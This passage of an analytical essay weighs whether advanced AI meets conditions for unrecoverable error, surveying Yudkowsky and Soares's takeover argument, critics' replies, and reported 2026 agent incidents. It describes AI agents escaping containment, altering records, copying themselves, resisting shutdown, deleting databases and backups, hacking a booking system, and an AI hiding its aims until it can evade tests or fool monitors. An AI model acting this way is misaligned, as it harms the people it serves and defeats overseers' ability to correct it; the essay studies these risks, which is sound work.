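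Regulators also tend to catch up. Carmakers put millions of dirty cars on the road before governments eventually made cars cleaner. The paper adds that such a late response counts as success only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. The car example is therefore good evidence about smog but little evidence about releases that people can't take back.

The period when cane toads were easy to control ended almost immediately. No industry depended on them and the growers had no reason to keep them, but control became difficult because the toads bred. When an organism spreads by itself, the time in which people know enough to correct a mistake and are still able to do so can shrink from decades to a single breeding season, and political will can't restore that opportunity once it has passed.

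Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not saying how to decide in advance who is affected by a technology. The table has the same problem, because most of its outcomes depend on whose losses are counted, and nobody in 1935 would have thought to count those of the yellow-spotted monitor.

### What ten famous failures can't show

Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways. If the doubtful ratings stand, the ten cases cover only eight of these combinations, and no case meets all five conditions. Only three cases involve wrong goals, one of them loosely. The other seven show how correction fails after other kinds of error, which is useful only to the extent that correcting a wrong goal takes the same steps.

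With only ten cases, changing a single rating can change the result. If the end of a company were rated irreversible, the only clear exception would disappear, and irreversibility would look necessary for an error to be unrecoverable. The table is better at disproving general claims than at supporting them. Slammer shows that fast replication doesn't always lead to permanent harm, but the table has too few cases to show how often it does.

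Ratings made after the event are also unreliable. Perrow recounts that US safety inspectors passed the West Virginia plant soon after the Bhopal disaster, then called it "an accident waiting to happen" after its own leak nine months later. Hindsight may have biased the ratings in the table in the same way. It is easy to describe the Chernobyl reactor as opaque and its shutdown system as defective when you know how it ended. Similar reactors ran for years, and an inspector might have rated them more favorably.

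The table's cases are biased towards sudden and memorable ones. It includes Chernobyl but omits pollution from coal-fired power stations, which did more harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts Chernobyl's toll at about 35 deaths soon after the accident and a projected 4,000 from cancer later. It also cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone.

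A good record also does not prove that a system is safe. If a type of disaster happens once every 50 years on average, there is about a 55% chance of getting through any 30 years without one.

The most important omission is near misses. Suppose that 1,000 firms run fast trading systems that their staff don't fully understand, and that in 995 of them somebody stops a serious fault early. Newspapers would report the other five, and a table built from those reports would make it look as if speed and opacity always lead to ruin. Civil aviation avoids much of this problem by tracking harmless failures as carefully as crashes. To test the five conditions properly, researchers would need similar records from other fields, with each system rated before anyone knew whether it would fail.

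## Whether advanced AI meets the conditions

None of the ten failures combined all five conditions, and each left a larger party that could carry on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a sufficiently advanced AI would leave nobody to carry on. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Soares now leads, and both worked on the 2015 paper "Corrigibility". Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, which they define as a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They don't predict when someone will build one, and they aren't worried about present systems.

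### From a wrong goal to a disaster

The argument starts with how companies make AI models. Engineers run an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers over months of training, rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can look at those numbers and tell what the model will do (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted".

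*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training a system to succeed also gives it goals, if only in the sense that a chess program acts as though it wants to win. Those goals only have to match what the trainers want in situations that come up in training. The book compares this to evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but left them with a craving for ice cream. Adler, in a review of the same title, adds that someone who knew about evolution might have predicted a taste for fat and sugar, but would hardly have predicted that people would want them frozen.

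Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that a superintelligence could achieve most such goals better without people, who use up resources and might build a rival. They claim it would win any conflict because chips switch far faster than neurons fire, a program can copy itself in minutes, and a superintelligence might use science that nobody else understands yet.

Kraus questions the comparison with evolution, because no engineer could pause evolution, run tests and make changes. AI developers can do these things, so their systems may end up much closer to what they want. But supervision doesn't guarantee this. Engineers supervised the program that chose patients for extra help, and it still ranked them by cost.

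Kraus also doubts that the AI would win, since intelligence isn't the same as power. The book tells the story of an AI called Sable that steals its own weights, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. He points out that each step suggests a defence, such as better security for the weights or a cheap model that reads everything a stronger one writes. Billions of other AI agents might also oppose a takeover. The book's authors reply that people wouldn't know how to steer those agents either, and that the agents might work together and leave people out.

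One can accept part of this. Adler cites the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who fully expects an AI to escape from a laboratory one day and spread across the internet, but doubts that it could cause human extinction. On that view, the escape could be irreversible but still bearable for humanity.

Kraus found it implausible that the developers in the Sable story do no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI is behind the attacks. The Hugging Face incident supports him on the second point, since the company soon knew that AI agents had attacked it. But the lack of safety testing now looks less implausible, because OpenAI was testing its models without its usual monitors.

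### Probes, reactors and attackers

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to three difficult kinds of engineering, each of which illustrates one of the five conditions. A defect in a space probe may appear only after launch, when nobody can reach the probe to repair it. A nuclear reactor can go out of control faster than its operators can respond, and the margin for error may be small. Computer security has to withstand an opponent who looks for the one case the designer forgot, and with a superintelligence that opponent could be the system itself, interfering with attempts to correct it.

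NASA's Mars Polar Lander appears to have crashed because its designers hadn't foreseen everything it would encounter, at a cost of more than $100 million. Adler notes that a space agency can pay for another attempt after losing a lander, whereas a failure with advanced AI might not allow one. He also thinks nuclear reactors are easier than AI in one respect, because physicists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs away, and nobody knows the corresponding number for AI.

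Kraus warns that comparisons can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. The book's online supplement lists ways in which superintelligence could be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus replies that one could just as easily say that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives and AI from fairly harmless chat assistants. People could keep making such comparisons indefinitely. They are more useful as a list of things to check, such as whether tests on a weak AI differ from the real conditions as much as Earth differs from Mars.

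### The first attempt that counts

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the greatest difficulty is the gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it could do both. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

They think people could solve alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, through trial and error, as they did with flight. When early pilots crashed, others were left to build better aircraft, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to improve the design.

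The researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the first attempt beyond this point has to succeed, but denies that people can learn nothing from earlier failures. How much they can learn depends on how much changes between the earlier attempts and that one. Suppose 20 relevant things change, and the developers have a 95% chance of dealing with each. They would deal with all 20 only 36% of the time, so they would probably fail if every miss were fatal. If only one miss in ten were fatal, they would survive about 90% of the time. Nobody knows the real numbers, and one misunderstanding could cause several misses at once.

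Kraus suggests that developers could cross the gap gradually, using each generation of AI to make the next one safer. The authors reply that an AI people can safely test is in "a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus answers that they don't explain why the two regimes should be so sharply divided. If progress is steady, the last harmless model may be very similar to the first dangerous one.

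Advancing AI in small steps helps with most kinds of error, but much less if the AI is hiding its aims. Suppose an employer tests a bookkeeper's honesty by giving him £50 to look after, then £60, then £70. If he is careless, the employer will find out while little money is at stake. If he is waiting for the day he can disappear with £5 million, he will pass every test until then, however slowly the sums rise. So the pace of progress matters less than whether an AI is behaving well only because it can't yet get away with behaving badly.

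Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could speed up research on alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to help people see what is going on inside a model, but say that seeing a problem doesn't fix it. They also argue that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good proposals from bad ones. That last claim is too strong, because people can check some proposals. For example, researchers could train a small model to have a hidden goal and see whether a new tool finds it. They would have more trouble showing that the tool works on a model that knows about the tool and tries to mislead it. Kraus concedes that AI systems might not be much help until they are dangerous, but thinks it is hard to rule out that useful and reasonably safe ones will come first.

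Another suggestion is to detect a failure early and switch the system off before it can escape. Adler points out that the detection would then have to work the first time. But he is torn, because it seems possible to make the safeguards more robust by adding detection. If three alarms each miss one escape in ten and fail independently, all three will miss only one escape in 1,000. They might not fail independently, though, if the AI can fool them all with the same trick.

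### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that deployment will be a long series of tests rather than a single decisive attempt. In their view, the danger depends on how much power people give an AI, and they expect organisations to give it power step by step. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a more important job.

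This resembles the regular checks in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and like them it works only if somebody sees the failure. A robot that steals paperclips fails visibly, but a system that behaves well until it has more power would pass the checks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they see it as an engineering problem, because defenders can examine the inside of a model and better AI also makes deception easier to detect. Their main defences, which don't depend on the model's goals, are to give a system only the access it needs, make its actions reversible where possible and stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.

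They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether a war will happen.

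The distinction is useful, but a speculative risk can still be worth a lot of effort. Adler argues that even a 1–2% chance of everyone dying would be an outlandish risk to accept if people could do anything about it. Astronomers could measure the asteroid without bringing it closer, and some AI research is equally safe. But if building the system is the only conclusive test, the test creates the danger.

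The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, notes that they don't apply their account of people staying in charge to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually described. If they are right, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument fails at the outset, but if they are wrong, the essay does little to show whether ordinary safeguards would hold. The essay also leaves out military AI, where the pressure to deploy a system early might be greatest.

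The events of 2026 led Narayanan and Kapoor to change their minds on some points. The Indian Express reports that in a new essay they admit that companies have put basic controls in place less well than the two had expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak ones. This is a significant concession because their case relied on organisations being careful. But they still don't think people are losing control, because the agents were working on tasks people had given them, people could intervene, and there was little sign that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

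### Present systems, one condition at a time

Today's agents already act quickly, are partly opaque, and can do irreversible damage if they have the wrong permissions. The evidence that they can replicate themselves and interfere with correction comes mostly from tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few jobs need superhuman speed, and that people can leave those to narrow automatic tools, as they do in reactor control. But an agent may act quickly even when the job doesn't need it. The Indian Express' *AI's real danger is not the future* describes an accident at a Bengaluru project that makes digital records of old inscriptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was clearing a software cache when a misplaced quotation mark or similar slip turned its command into one that deleted files. The agent took four minutes to recognise the problem, and its own safety system then twice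 blocked its attempt to stop the deletion. The project lost about 15% of its records, including photographs of temples and coins. This was a malfunction rather than a wrong goal, but it shows that a safeguard can also block a correction.

How much an agent can destroy depends on what it can reach. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan mention an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and every backup. The company could have prevented most of the loss by keeping one copy where the agent had no access. They note that software used to freeze or crash when it failed, whereas agents often keep going. Stories about genies and King Midas are old warnings about badly worded wishes. Schneier and Raghavan write that wishes now come true faster and fewer people have to agree to them first.

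Present models are opaque, though less so than their weights suggest, because many write out their reasoning. Often there is too much of it to read. Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, points to the more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents left behind, along with their reasoning and records of the tools they used. The agents didn't volunteer any of this. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, recounts a conversation in which the journalist Ezra Klein remarked to the AI policy researcher Helen Toner that no agent ever asked the staff whether they wanted it to use the message board.

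Models have copied themselves between weakly defended computers and have sometimes resisted shutdown in experiments. Nobody has shown one surviving for long on its own while people tried to remove it. OpenAI's agents altered some records, but each version stopped once staff found it and shut it down.

Exposure is also still limited, because no agent controls most of what a society depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that if one agent ran almost every consumer device, a single mistake could destroy data on a huge scale. Tondapu, in *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*, expects exposure to grow through small, convenient decisions. A user might let an assistant read their calendar, then send emails, and later access payments. Each permission makes the assistant more useful but also makes its mistakes more harmful.

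### Weights that nobody can recall

When a company runs a model on its own servers and finds a fault, it can replace the model for every user at once. If the new version turns out worse, it can bring back the old one. It can't do this after publishing the weights, because people can keep running their copies.

| What people want to do | The company runs the model | The weights are public |
|---|---|---|
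| Stop the model | Turn off the servers | Get every holder to stop |
| Change its behaviour | Retrain it and replace it for everyone | Publish a new version, which holders may ignore |
| Block harmful requests | Add filters and update them | Ask holders to keep the filters |
| Notice harm | Check the usage records | Rely on holders, victims and investigators |
| Reverse the release | Withdraw access | Impossible |

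Ordinary software can be fixed even after it is made public. The patch for the Slammer worm worked because the people who had to install it were the worm's potential victims, so they wanted it. When a public model has a dangerous ability, the person who would have to install the fix may be the one who wants to use the ability. Everyone else then has to protect whatever the model might attack.

Publishing weights therefore has its own version of the gap between before and after, even when the model is not superintelligent. Developers can test the model as much as they like beforehand, but they can't recall it once it is published, so the decision to publish has to be right the first time. A mistake may not matter much if the model's only flaw is harmless, such as writing bad poetry, because nobody would need to recall it.

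Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for publishing weights anyway. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcing a ban would require increasing surveillance. Public models let defenders look for flaws in their own systems, and they let researchers outside a few companies study how models work. They also reduce the danger of everyone relying on the same model, where one flaw could affect every product built on it. Worms spread widely in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many computers ran Windows. Keeping weights private therefore makes a model easier to correct, but it can expose more products to the same flaw.

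Narayanan and Kapoor favour judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger the model adds to what people can already do without it. This is sensible for any one decision but can mislead over a series of them, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each of ten releases adds 10% to what an attacker can do, the tenth will look as minor as the first, but together they will have multiplied the attacker's abilities by about 2.6.

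They acknowledge that if they are wrong, public models could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course. But a change of course can affect only later releases, because a company can't take back weights it has published. A company that waits six months can still publish, so waiting has option value if the company will learn something in that time. The option value is much smaller if a rival is about to publish a similar model anyway. Waiting also leaves defenders without the model in the meantime.

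Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, worries more about organisations running open-weight models carelessly than about the incidents at the large laboratories. Any organisation can run an open-weight model and give it dangerous tools, and many have little idea how to contain one. When OpenAI's agents broke out, a single company could eventually shut them all down. If a thousand organisations ran the same model carelessly, each would have to notice and stop its own agents.

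### What a pause can correct

Laboratories can pause work on a model that they still control. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, an unreleased model it was developing, wherever that work didn't meet its new security requirements. Anadolu reports that tests had shown advances in programming and hacking, and that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra would reach the level it calls "critical".

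This is good evidence that people inside a company can use its correction channel, but weaker evidence that they will use it in time, because OpenAI acted a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A pause also stops work without fixing the model. Tondapu similarly argues that slowing down in general could give researchers time to solve the control problem but doesn't solve it.

A pause also cannot undo the effects of anything that has already left the company. If Anthropic had switched off Mythos 5, the malicious package that the model published would still have been on 15 other organisations' systems. Similarly, cancelling a release keeps one more model from getting out but does not affect weights that people have already downloaded or stolen.

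Competition makes pauses hard to sustain. In July, 1,378 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support international regulation. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told executives there that he thought it reasonable for a company to keep going while others did, but hoped the companies were privately asking governments to step in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since urged the industry to "pace the frontier", as The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* reports.

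One company paused part of its work in August, so Hindustan Times goes too far in complaining that companies call for a slowdown but never seem to follow through. The leaders of Finland and Norway want a safeguard that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. In September they announced a declaration calling for compulsory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail them. Such a law would apply at the last point when people can still contain a model.

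### Contained, but is that reassuring?

Observers agree on most of the facts about the 2026 incidents but disagree about what they mean. According to Rao, people at one extreme see the Hugging Face attack as the first outbreak of a machine civilisation, while those at the other see badly isolated software with too many privileges.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is closer to the second view. He told Anadolu that the incidents show agents using unwanted means to reach the goals people gave them. He said the science-fiction scenario of an AI that rapidly becomes too capable to control "does not seem to be a scenario that has come to pass". He also suspects companies of exaggerating, since stories about powerful AI attract investment and may lead to regulation that suits them.

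Some people first took the Hugging Face attack for a publicity stunt. Bruce Schneier, the security specialist who co-wrote the essay on genies, thinks this explanation has become harder to believe because similar behaviour has since appeared in other tests, including those by the UK AI Security Institute. It has also appeared outside tests. An Australian man reportedly asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class, and it hacked the booking system and cancelled another customer's place. The goal he gave it was incomplete, as proxies often are, but a gym can easily give a customer their place back.

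Thickstun and Schneier largely agree about what happened. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses stronger language. According to Hindustan Times, he said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, because the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. He added that these events have so far occurred in cyberspace but could easily occur in financial markets.

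Part of this dispute is about what "loss of control" means. In *Reframing AI loss of control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) examine what it means to have control. A United Nations scientific panel has defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition Russell has a good case, since OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for weeks. But its staff could stop them once they understood the problem, so the correction channel was not permanently damaged. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology rates three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its own scale for loss of control.

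The rest of the dispute is about how hard the agents were to contain. Alderson, in *AI safety vs security*, finds it difficult to see why anyone thought OpenAI's precautions would hold highly capable agents. He also notes that Anthropic has since set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which suggests it hadn't done so before. If the barriers were weak, we can learn from the escapes that leading companies were relying on weak barriers, but little about whether strong ones would fail.

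The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term "normal accident" to the attack. The agents did interact in ways nobody had planned, but the term fits badly by Perrow's own standard because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and let the test run after a warning.

A count of incidents doesn't settle whether advanced AI meets the conditions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, recorded 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The number could rise because agents are getting harder to control, because more people use them or because journalists have started looking for incidents. If the number of agents doubled and incidents rose by 8%, the average agent would have become safer.

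Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The Indian Express column on the AI race objects that nobody can calculate such a probability for a kind of intelligence that doesn't exist yet, but still favours precautions.

People contained every incident, which could itself become a danger. Fowler cites the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who sees a "normalization of deviance" in AI, in which people get used to warning signs because no disaster has followed. The phrase comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had found damaged seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, but NASA had come to treat the damage as an acceptable risk because each shuttle had come home safely.
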